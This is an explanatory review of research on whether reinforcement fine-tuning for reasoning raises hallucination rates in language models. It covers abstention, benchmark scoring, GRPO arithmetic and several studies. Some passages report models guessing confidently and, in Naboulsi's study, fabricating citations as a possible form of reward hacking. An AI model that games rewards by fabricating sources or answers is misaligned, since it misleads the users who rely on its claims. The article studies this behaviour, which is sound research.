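# Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Make Language Models Hallucinate More?

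## How reasoning models are trained and how hallucination is counted

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It sometimes produces false statements as fluently as true ones, and researchers call these false statements hallucinations. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Developers train many of them with reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model attempts problems, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. This method has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. Research groups began testing in 2025 whether it also makes models hallucinate more, and they have reached different conclusions.

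The dispute is over whether a reasoning model gives more wrong answers than the model it came from, and whether reinforcement learning is the cause. More wrong answers would be only weak evidence that reinforcement learning is the cause, because developers usually change several things between one model and the next.

The word "hallucination" also covers two different failures in this literature. A factual hallucination is a false claim about the world, such as the wrong name for a prize winner. The other failure is a definite reply to an unanswerable question, one with no determinate answer because information is missing, a premise is false or nobody knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The owner doesn't state the dog's weight, so any specific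 dose would be made up. The model should abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer or asking for the missing information.

### From base model to reasoning model

Developers start by training a base model only to predict text across a very large collection of documents. Most of the final model's information about the world comes from this stage. But a base model only continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers therefore train it to imitate good responses to example requests. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and it produces an instruction-tuned model, the ordinary kind of chatbot.

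Training for long reasoning comes after that, or is sometimes applied directly to the base model. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), Yao, Liu and colleagues sort the common training recipes into three types.

| Recipe | What the developer does | Reinforcement learning on this model? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start, then reinforcement fine-tuning | Trains the model to imitate long reasoning examples, then rewards it for correct answers | Yes | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, GLM-4-Z1-32B |
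| Reinforcement fine-tuning alone | Skips the examples and rewards correct answers from the outset | Yes | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, DAPO-Qwen-32B |
| Distillation | Trains the model to imitate reasoning that a stronger model wrote, and stops there | No | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Qwen3-14B |

The last row covers distillation. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a family of smaller models with "R1" in their names that learned from the large R1 model's written reasoning, without any reinforcement learning of their own. If one of them hallucinates more than its predecessor, the direct cause must be the training on R1's reasoning. Distillation takes much less compute than reinforcement learning, which is why so many of the reasoning models that outsiders can download and test are distilled.

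Reinforcement fine-tuning runs in a loop. The model receives a problem whose solution the developer already has, usually in mathematics or code, and writes out its reasoning and a final answer. A program compares the final answer with the stored solution and returns a reward. The simplest and most common kind is an outcome reward, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, regardless of the reasoning. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the average reward across all the problems. The developer doesn't tell the model how to reason, so the model makes many attempts and training reinforces the ones that reach a correct answer.

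### Right, wrong and abstained

A factual question with a single answer has three possible outcomes. The model can be right, it can be wrong, or it can abstain. Published scores very often count only the right answers, and that can hide the thing a reader most wants to know. Suppose two models each face the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 28 |
| Wrong | 40 | 70 |
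| Abstained | 36 | 2 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 24% | 28% |
| Accuracy over attempted questions | 37.5% | 28.6% |

B leads A by 4 points on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, but it also gives 30 more wrong answers, so a reader has less reason to believe any one of its replies. If B guesses on 34 questions where A abstains, and otherwise does the same as A, then 4 of those guesses are right and 30 are wrong, a success rate of about 12%. B could therefore do much worse on the second measure without having lost any knowledge.

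OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a similar real example, comparing two of the company's small reasoning models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The newer model is slightly less accurate but makes about a third as many errors. Both are reasoning models, so long reasoning alone does not determine how often a model abstains.

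The accompanying paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), attributes the persistence of hallucination partly to this accuracy-only grading. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while one that admits it doesn't know has none, so guessing has the higher expected score.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a score that penalizes errors by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and minus *p* for a wrong answer. If a model's chance of being right is *c*, an attempt earns *c* − *p*(1 − *c*) on average, which is positive only when *c* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*). With *p* set to 9, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 90%. With *p* at 0, the score is plain accuracy, and a guess can raise it but never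 lower it. In the 100-question example, model A overtakes B once *p* exceeds about 0.13, so even a small penalty reverses the ranking. The paper also reports an F-score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. It is 29.3 for A and 28.3 for B, so it barely separates the two models, although they behave very differently.

Counting only wrong answers would also be a mistake, because a model that abstained on every question would have none. In the 2024 results of Wei and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku gave wrong answers to 19.6% of questions and GPT-4o mini to 90.5%. Haiku's figure was lower largely because it abstained on 75.3% of the questions. It answered only 5.1% correctly, against 8.6% for GPT-4o mini. Some abstentions are honest, but others are over-abstention, meaning that the model could have answered correctly. To tell what training changed, we need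 at least the rates of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, measured before and after training.

### The tests

SimpleQA, the test behind those figures, consists of 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Wei and colleagues kept a question only if two people independently gave the same answer and at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models was wrong. Because of that second condition, the set is hard and its error rates are a poor guide to everyday use. From a further check of 1,000 questions, Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the reference answers are faulty. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions, removing duplicates and wrong labels and balancing the topics.

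A second language model grades the replies, and the wording of its instructions can change which ones count as hallucinations. Under the original rules, a reply that leaves out part of the reference answer without contradicting it counts as "not attempted". Under a grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing new information in a model's weights, incomplete answers count as "incorrect", and only refusals, admissions of ignorance and replies too vague to make a claim count as "not attempted". A reply that gives only the year when the full date is required could therefore count as an abstention under the original rules and a hallucination under the *Cortex* prompt.

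TriviaQA is older and easier. Its designers supplied a passage with each question so that a model could look up the answer. Yao and colleagues used 17,944 of the questions without the passages, so the model had to rely on what it had stored in its weights. They also replaced exact text matching with a judge model, because a correct answer can take several forms. For example, the reference answer to one question is "Abode of Peace", another name for Brunei. On both TriviaQA and SimpleQA, however, they report only accuracy. A fall in their tables could mean more wrong answers, more abstentions, or more cases where the model got stuck in its reasoning and never produced a proper answer. They observed this last problem in some models.

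Abstaining is the only good response to an unanswerable question, so the score is the share of questions on which the model abstains. SelfAware contains 1,032 such questions about the world ("where are all aliens located?"). *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) used it with an extra sentence telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it does not know the answer. This makes scoring simple, but it also means the test measures whether a model abstains when the instructions offer that option, which is easier than abstaining unprompted.

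AbstentionBench gives no such hint in its standard form. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled it from 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and included answerable ones to catch models that abstain too often. The unanswerable questions fall into six groups: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the facts may have changed since training, the answer depends on personal opinion, the context lacks a needed detail, or the user's intention is unclear. For three of the datasets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in existing mathematics and science problems, leaving out the information needed to answer it.

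AbstentionBench defines abstention broadly. A plain "I don't know", a caveat or a partial answer can all count, so another language model (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) judges each reply. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a hand-checked sample. The 12% error rate has a limited effect on comparisons if the errors fall equally on the models being compared. But the hand-checked replies came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are not reasoning models, so the check did not directly test whether the judge is as accurate on replies from reasoning models. Large gaps between models on AbstentionBench are therefore more reliable than small ones.

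### The figures that started the argument

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with a system card (a developer's safety report on a new model). The system card compares both models with the earlier o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly known facts about people (OpenAI, 2025).

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
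| PersonQA: hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA: accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA: hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

The doubling from 16% to 33% made headlines because o3 was the more capable model. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's hallucination rate to its size, saying that smaller models have less knowledge and hallucinate more. It wrote that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate claims as well as more false ones. It added that the cause needed more research.

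The numbers fit that account. If both rates are shares of all questions, as the SimpleQA figures suggest, o1 abstained on about 37% of PersonQA questions and o3 on about 8%. Out of every 100 questions, o3 attempted about 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. Accuracy on attempted questions fell from roughly 75% for o1 to 64% for o3. So o3 resembles model B in the example above, except that its extra attempts succeeded far more often than B's.

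The card cannot show that reinforcement learning was responsible, because OpenAI trained both o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning and the table contains no model trained without it. PersonQA is also an internal test. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, could find no further details about it and doubted that the result justified dozens of headlines.

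An earlier observation from OpenAI points the other way. In *Introducing SimpleQA*, the company noted that its first reasoning models abstained more often than its ordinary ones. Wei and colleagues report abstention rates of 28.5% for o1-mini against 0.9% for GPT-4o mini, and 9.2% for o1-preview against 1.0% for GPT-4o. OpenAI suggested that the models might be using their reasoning to notice what they did not know. DeepSeek also reported better SimpleQA results for R1 after its reasoning training. This disagreement with the o3 result prompted the study by Yao and colleagues.

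Developers have since changed what they report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI counted how often the new model's responses contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged error. It found substantially fewer errors than with the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the largest drop when the model did very little reasoning. OpenAI warned against treating these rates as error rates in ordinary use. Its card for GPT-5.6 likewise uses flagged conversations as the only hallucination test.

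Other OpenAI figures from 2026 are relative reductions. The Verge (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its GPT-5.3 counterpart on medical, legal and financial prompts. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 68% fewer responses with at least one factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant.

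If these numbers hold up, they suggest that reasoning models don't have to get worse with each generation. They don't show how much of the improvement comes from abstaining. The flagged conversations also favor newer models, because users flagged them after an older model had failed.

Anthropic reports correct, incorrect and unsure answers separately. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party guide to the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly. On a deliberately difficult multilingual test, it was wrong on 12.1% of questions and unsure on 55.2%. The guide also reports that the model rejected 80.0% of false premises, up from 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. None of these figures compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

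### What a fair comparison needs

To show that a training step caused a change, researchers have to start from the same weights, change only that step, and test both versions with the same prompt and scoring. Models with different starting weights may differ in what they know. If the prompt permits "I don't know" for only one model, the prompt alone may explain the whole difference in their results. Few studies meet all of these conditions, and study designs vary considerably in how close they come.

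The weakest design compares released models, such as o1 and o3, whose lineages differ or cannot be reconstructed by outsiders. Some of the pairs in Yao and colleagues' study are only a little better. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned sibling, because the base model behind R1 was too expensive for them to run. They also had to use a sibling for GLM-4-Z1-9B, because the developer had not released the true starting model. And they compared Qwen3-32B with itself, with reasoning switched on and off. This keeps the weights constant, but it tests only the effect of reasoning while answering, not the effect of the training that both modes share.

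Comparing a released model with its starting checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) gives stronger evidence, because the two share an architecture and the original training text. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, and the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The comparison reflects everything the developer did in between, which for the distilled Llama model was training it to imitate R1's reasoning. Yao and colleagues made similar comparisons for reinforcement learning without a cold start, using pairs such as MiMo-7B-RL-Zero and its base model. Base models do not follow instructions well, so the researchers gave them three worked examples, and gave the same examples to the models that expect a chat format.

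Researchers can narrow down the cause of a change further by comparing successive checkpoints of a single training run. The developers of Tülu 3, an openly documented series built on Llama 3.1, saved the weights after supervised fine-tuning, after training on preferred responses, and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and instruction-following tasks with checkable answers. Kirichenko and colleagues ran all of these checkpoints through AbstentionBench, which lets them attribute a change to one stage. However, outsiders cannot reorder the stages, or change the reward and run the last stage again.

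Researchers who train the models themselves can test whether the training causes hallucination. Shi and colleagues applied reinforcement fine-tuning to four open-weight models, two base and two instruction-tuned, using about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They then repeated the training with 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. This is the best design available for questions of cause, but the models are small, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters (individual weights). Even so, 200 steps of training on one of the larger ones took about 150 hours of processor time on A100 chips. The results are good evidence about what the reward did to these models, but much weaker evidence about a commercial system that went through several more stages of training.

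## The view that outcome rewards train models not to abstain

Shi and colleagues ran the most direct test of the view that reinforcement fine-tuning teaches models to answer when they should abstain, an effect they call a "hallucination tax". The view also rests on a simple arithmetic argument about incentives, which applies to any training that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else.

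### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly. Under an outcome reward, a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. Attempting the question therefore earns *p* on average, which is more than abstaining earns whenever *p* is above 0, even if it is only one in a thousand.

Suppose the model answers the question a share *q* of the time and abstains otherwise. Its average reward is *q* × *p*. Training can increase that by raising *p*, which is what the developer wants, or by raising *q*. A model that can't get much better at a problem can still increase its reward by abstaining less often. As long as *p* is above 0, the reward is highest when *q* is 1, meaning the model never abstains.

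The incentive shrinks with *p*, however. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday instead of abstaining gains 1/365 of a point on average. On an unanswerable question *p* is 0, so guessing and abstaining earn the same reward, and the model has no direct incentive to answer. If training makes the model answer such questions anyway, the model must be generalizing from questions that do have answers.

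### One training step, worked through

Many developers use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for this training. The model writes several responses to the same problem, and the algorithm compares each response's reward with the group's average. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, give the formula for the resulting score, which is known as the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

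Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage gives a stronger push.

If a group of eight responses has one correct answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions, the average reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33.

| Response | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
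|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 | −0.38 | −1.89 |
| Abstained | 2 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.76 |

(Some software calculates the standard deviation slightly differently and gets +2.47 and −0.35, which makes no difference to the argument.)

This step favors attempting over abstaining, even though five of the six attempts failed and a wrong answer gets the same score as an abstention. The model doesn't know in advance which attempt will succeed, and the successful one has a lot in common with the five failures, such as starting a calculation and committing to a number at the end. The total advantage is about +0.76 for the six attempts and −0.76 for the two abstentions.

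How strongly outcome rewards discourage abstaining depends on how often the model succeeds. If a share *s* of the responses in a group is correct, each correct response gets an advantage of √((1 − *s*)/*s*) and each of the others gets −√(*s*/(1 − *s*)). With four correct responses out of eight, the advantages are +1 and −1. With seven correct, an abstention gets −2.65. So the algorithm discourages abstention most on problems the model nearly always solves, where abstaining would usually be over-abstention. This counts in favor of outcome rewards, but an abstention can never get a positive advantage, even on a problem the model has no hope of solving, because abstaining earns 0 and no response can earn less.

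If none of the eight responses is correct, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group, whether the responses are confident wrong answers or abstentions. Li and Ng prove that training also can't correct a model that has become certain of one wrong answer, because the model never produces the correct answer and so never earns a reward.

Li and Ng also argue that outcome rewards raise the risk of hallucination by making the model vary its responses. When correct answers are rare, most attempts teach the model nothing and a few change it a lot, so the model has to keep its responses varied to find the correct ones. This argument is weaker because it concerns how widely a model searches during training and doesn't show how often the finished model will make a false claim.

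The case against outcome rewards requires two things that the arithmetic doesn't show. First, the model has to abstain sometimes during training. In a group without abstentions, the advantages of the attempts add up to zero, so there is no overall push towards attempting. Second, the habit of attempting has to spread from the training problems to other kinds of questions, because pure guesses are too rarely right to teach much on their own. If a model guesses a birthday eight times at random, there is only about a 2% chance that any guess is correct, so about 98% of such groups would have no effect.

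The position paper *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) argues that the habit of not abstaining does spread. When GRPO trains a model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, any response without the right number gets a reward of 0. Ravikumar concludes that training selects for "numeric outputs whether or not they are correct". This goes too far, since GRPO scores responses relative to one another and gives a wrong number the same negative score as an abstention. Training favors numeric answers only on average, and only when some of them are right.

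Ravikumar's main evidence is a 2026 study by Yin and colleagues of models that use external tools. According to Ravikumar, reinforcement learning on GSM8K made models more likely to call unavailable tools, even though the training involved no tools. That would be a clear case of a habit spreading from mathematics to tool use. But Ravikumar also reports that the problem appeared when the researchers switched reasoning on through the prompt, without further training, which the incentive to guess during training can't explain.

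### The same argument about benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues apply the incentive argument to the tests that researchers use to grade finished models. They prove that if a test gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best choice, however uncertain the model is. They also check ten popular benchmarks and find that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair response that contains a hallucination.

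*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and extends it to reward models, which score responses during training. If a reward model scores long, confident responses higher than accurate ones, training will push the language model towards detailed fabrications. Reinforcement fine-tuning on mathematics avoids this problem because a program checks each answer against a stored solution.

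Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination starts when a base model learns to predict text, and that it would happen even if that text contained no errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the base model to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. Later training can reduce these errors, and the incentive argument is only meant to explain why they survive.

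They also note that reasoning removes one kind of error. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The reasoning model R1 spells the word out and reliably gets the right answer, 1. So a model can make fewer mistakes of this kind after reasoning training and still guess more often about facts it hasn't learned.

The later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* and adds an experiment. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting a method that reduces hallucination. They gave the SimpleQA questions to four commercial reasoning models under two conditions. In the ordinary condition, the model simply answered. In the other, it answered each question twice and judged whether the answers agreed. It gave the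 first answer if they did and abstained if they did not.

The table shows results as percentages of all questions. The paper gives accuracy and a score that subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so the share of wrong answers is accuracy minus this score.

| Model | Right, ordinary | Wrong, ordinary | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
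| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, along with 7 right ones. Most users would probably welcome that trade-off. But all four models lost accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test will score errors and abstentions. When they did this, the models abstained more as the stated penalty for errors rose, and a check they tested improved the score at every penalty they tried. Telling the models to make their best guess raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%. The successor to o4-mini had scored slightly lower than o4-mini on plain accuracy while making far fewer errors. Once the instructions stated the scoring, it was also more accurate than o4-mini,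 because it had been abstaining on some questions it could have answered.

The models were still overconfident. With a stated penalty of 3 points for each error, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero at that penalty, so they would have done better abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal also has a practical limit, because users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be.

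The experiment involved no training, so none of this shows that reinforcement learning makes models hallucinate. A training reward changes a model's weights directly, whereas a benchmark affects the model only through its developer, who may use scores to choose between versions. Ravikumar separates these two influences and argues that better benchmarks are necessary but not sufficient. The results also show that developers can offset the incentive to guess. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions in the ordinary condition, where the prompt did not invite abstention.

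Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of the incentive by measuring how often models invent references before and after post-training (all the training that follows the base model). "Reward hacking" means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Here, a response with invented sources could look well supported to anyone who doesn't check them. Naboulsi registered the predictions in advance and used 900 questions about law, science and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation.

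Across twelve model checkpoints, fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. However, if the models had learned to fabricate because it was rewarded, fabrication should have risen most where the incentive was strongest. Naboulsi had registered that prediction, and it failed both in the original test and after Naboulsi added three more checkpoints to increase statistical power.

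Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", which seems right. Base models are poor at following instructions, so they may ignore a request for sources. A model that has learned to follow instructions will try to supply them and will sometimes make them up. The post-training in this study also combined several methods, so the rise isn't evidence about outcome rewards in particular. Naboulsi points out that proof would need an experiment that changes the reward during training.

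### The hallucination tax experiment

Shi and colleagues trained models with an outcome reward and measured abstention before and after. They used two base models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models were trained on competition problems from the DeepScaleR collection. In the standard version of the training, a correct answer earned 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention earned 0.

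They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. The model wrote one response to each problem instead of a group. A second network estimated the expected reward, and the algorithm compared the actual reward with that estimate. If the estimate was 0.4, a correct answer would get an advantage of +0.6, while a wrong answer and an abstention would both get −0.4. The incentive is the same as in the eight-response example. Each training run had 200 steps of 1,024 responses, or about five attempts at each problem.

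Shi and colleagues then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. The first was 600 mathematical word problems from UMWP, in which people had labelled the unanswerable questions. The second, SelfAware, contains questions about the world. The third, Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), consisted of 246 competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had altered to make them unanswerable. People checked every problem in this test set.

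In one altered problem that illustrates this failure, someone writes a set of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the question asks which number is missing. In the original problem, the integers start at 1, but the altered version leaves this out, so many different sets fit. After standard training, a model assumed that there were 18 integers, worked through the algebra and answered 37. Nothing in the problem supports that assumption, but the rest of the working looks like an ordinary solution.

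Abstention fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of the UMWP questions before training and 8% afterwards. The table gives the abstention rates after standard training.

| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 1% | 0% |

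Eleven of the twelve rates are below 10%. The low rates on SelfAware matter most for the wider argument. Because the training contained only mathematics, they suggest that the habit of answering spread to questions about the world, which must happen for the incentive argument to hold.

Because the researchers did the training themselves, their results are better evidence than a comparison between two commercial models. Chance differences between test questions can't explain a fall from 30% to 8% on 600 questions. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between repeated training runs, but the change went in the same direction in four models, which makes an accident less likely.

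### How much the experiment shows

The paper's abstract reports that standard training could reduce abstention "by more than 80%". That is a relative fall, and it can sound larger than it is because the models' average abstention rates started between 0 and 20%, according to the paper. A fall from 10% to 1%, for example, would be a relative fall of 90% but would add only 9 definite answers for every 100 unanswerable questions. Even the fall from 30% to 8% is 73% in relative terms and 22 percentage points in absolute terms. The models were already answering most unanswerable questions before the training, and the training removed most of their abstentions on the rest.

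Some of the paper's figures also appear to conflict. The table above gives Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a rate of 0% or 1% on all three sets after standard training. But the paper's discussion of how the models changed during training gives a rate of about 20 to 25% for the same model when the training data included no unanswerable problems. The higher figure may come from an earlier point in the run, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

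A harder problem is that the prompts in both training and the tests included a sentence inviting the model to reply "I don't know". Models in standard training saw this invitation about 200,000 times and were never rewarded for accepting it, so they may simply have learned to ignore it. That would be a narrower lesson than learning to answer everything, and it might not affect how the models behave with an ordinary prompt. Most developers don't include such an invitation in mathematics training. Their models may rarely abstain during training, in which case the reward would have few abstentions to discourage.

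The scoring also counted an abstention only if the exact phrase "I don't know" appeared in the box that marks the final answer. A model that wrote "there is not enough information" would have counted as hallucinating. This could distort the comparison in either direction. The base model might have abstained in its own words or left out the box, which would make its starting abstention rate look too low and the fall too small. But the fall would look too large if the trained model pointed out the missing information without using the required phrase. Checking how the models worded their replies would settle this. Later evidence from the Tülu 3 checkpoints helps because it is based on a broader definition of abstention.

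For answerable questions, the paper also reports accuracy but not how often the models abstained. Suppose that, before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said "I don't know" to 30% of unanswerable problems. If it also said this to 25% of answerable ones, it barely distinguished the two, and much of the abstention it lost in training would have been over-abstention. If it abstained on only 2% of answerable ones, the loss would be much more serious. We can't tell from the reported results which case is closer to the truth.

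The effect of the reward is also hard to separate from the effect of the training data. Every problem in the standard version had an answer, so the models could have learned that questions always have answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the same problems might have taught them the same thing without any reward. Shi and colleagues found that abstention recovered in three of the four models when they replaced a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded abstaining on them. This shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce abstention. But because they changed both the data and the rewarded behavior, we can't tell which had caused the original drop in abstention.

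Finally, all three test sets consist of questions with no determinate answer. *I-CALM* (2026), a paper on getting models to abstain when they are unsure, separates research on such questions from research on whether models can tell when they don't know an answer that exists. SelfAware is a factual test, but it belongs with the research on questions that have no determinate answer. For example, nobody can say where all aliens are located, and a model that names a place has failed to recognize this but hasn't misremembered a fact.

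The clearest prediction of the incentive argument is about questions like those in SimpleQA, where an answer exists and the model has a small chance of getting it right. Training with an outcome reward should make the model attempt more of these questions, giving a few more right answers and many more wrong ones. The change from o1 to o3 looked partly like this, but OpenAI had trained both models with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Shi and colleagues used only mathematics problems as their answerable questions, so their experiment doesn't test the prediction.

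## The view that the harm depends on the sequence of training stages

Yao and colleagues tested models on answerable factual questions, which Shi and colleagues left out. They concluded that reinforcement fine-tuning lowers factual accuracy when applied directly to a base model, but that accuracy rises when a supervised cold start comes first. Distillation, which stops after the supervised stage, also tends to lower accuracy. If they are right, reinforcement learning isn't harmful in itself, and developers can avoid the loss of accuracy by putting a supervised stage before it.

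### Twelve models and their predecessors

Yao and colleagues paired 12 released reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts and tested both on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched on, graded the answers. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right, with the non-reasoning model's score first.

| Recipe | Counterpart → reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
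|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start, then reinforcement | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement alone | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
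| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

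All eight scores rose in the two-stage group. In the two single-stage groups, 12 of the 16 scores fell. DeepMath-Zero and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained slightly on SimpleQA, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Qwen3-14B gained slightly on TriviaQA. Each of these four models lost more on the other test than it gained, so the average of the two scores fell for every single-stage model. Qwen3-14B's average fell by less than half a point, which hardly suggests serious damage.

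Most of the two-stage gains are small too. The 0.6-point rise for GLM-4-Z1-32B on SimpleQA amounts to about 26 questions out of 4,326, which chance could easily produce. The TriviaQA gains were measured on about four times as many questions and are too large to dismiss as chance.

The pattern as a whole is also unlikely to be due to chance. The four two-stage models are the top four of the 12 models by average change, and a random ordering would have a 1 in 495 chance of putting them there. So these four models probably share something that helps with factual questions, but it may not be the order of their training stages.

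### Loops and contradictions

Yao and colleagues blame two behaviors for the lower scores. In "flaw repetition", the model keeps rewording the same faulty idea, sometimes until it reaches its output limit. In "think-answer mismatch", the model's final answer differs from the one reached in its reasoning.

The paper gives an example of each. When asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero kept repeating the same false quotation and never gave an answer. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers. In its reasoning it settled on Freddie Keppard, which matches the reference answer, but it then replied that the founder was Fred Hager.

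To see how common these behaviors were, the researchers had Qwen3-32B check the reasoning behind wrong answers from one model of each type. The figures are percentages of each model's wrong answers.

| Model | Repetition, SimpleQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (two stages) | 5.6 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| DeepMath-Zero (reinforcement alone) | 17.8 | 4.6 | 14.7 | 4.3 |
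| R1-Distill-Qwen (distillation) | 9.7 | 1.0 | 17.9 | 1.7 |

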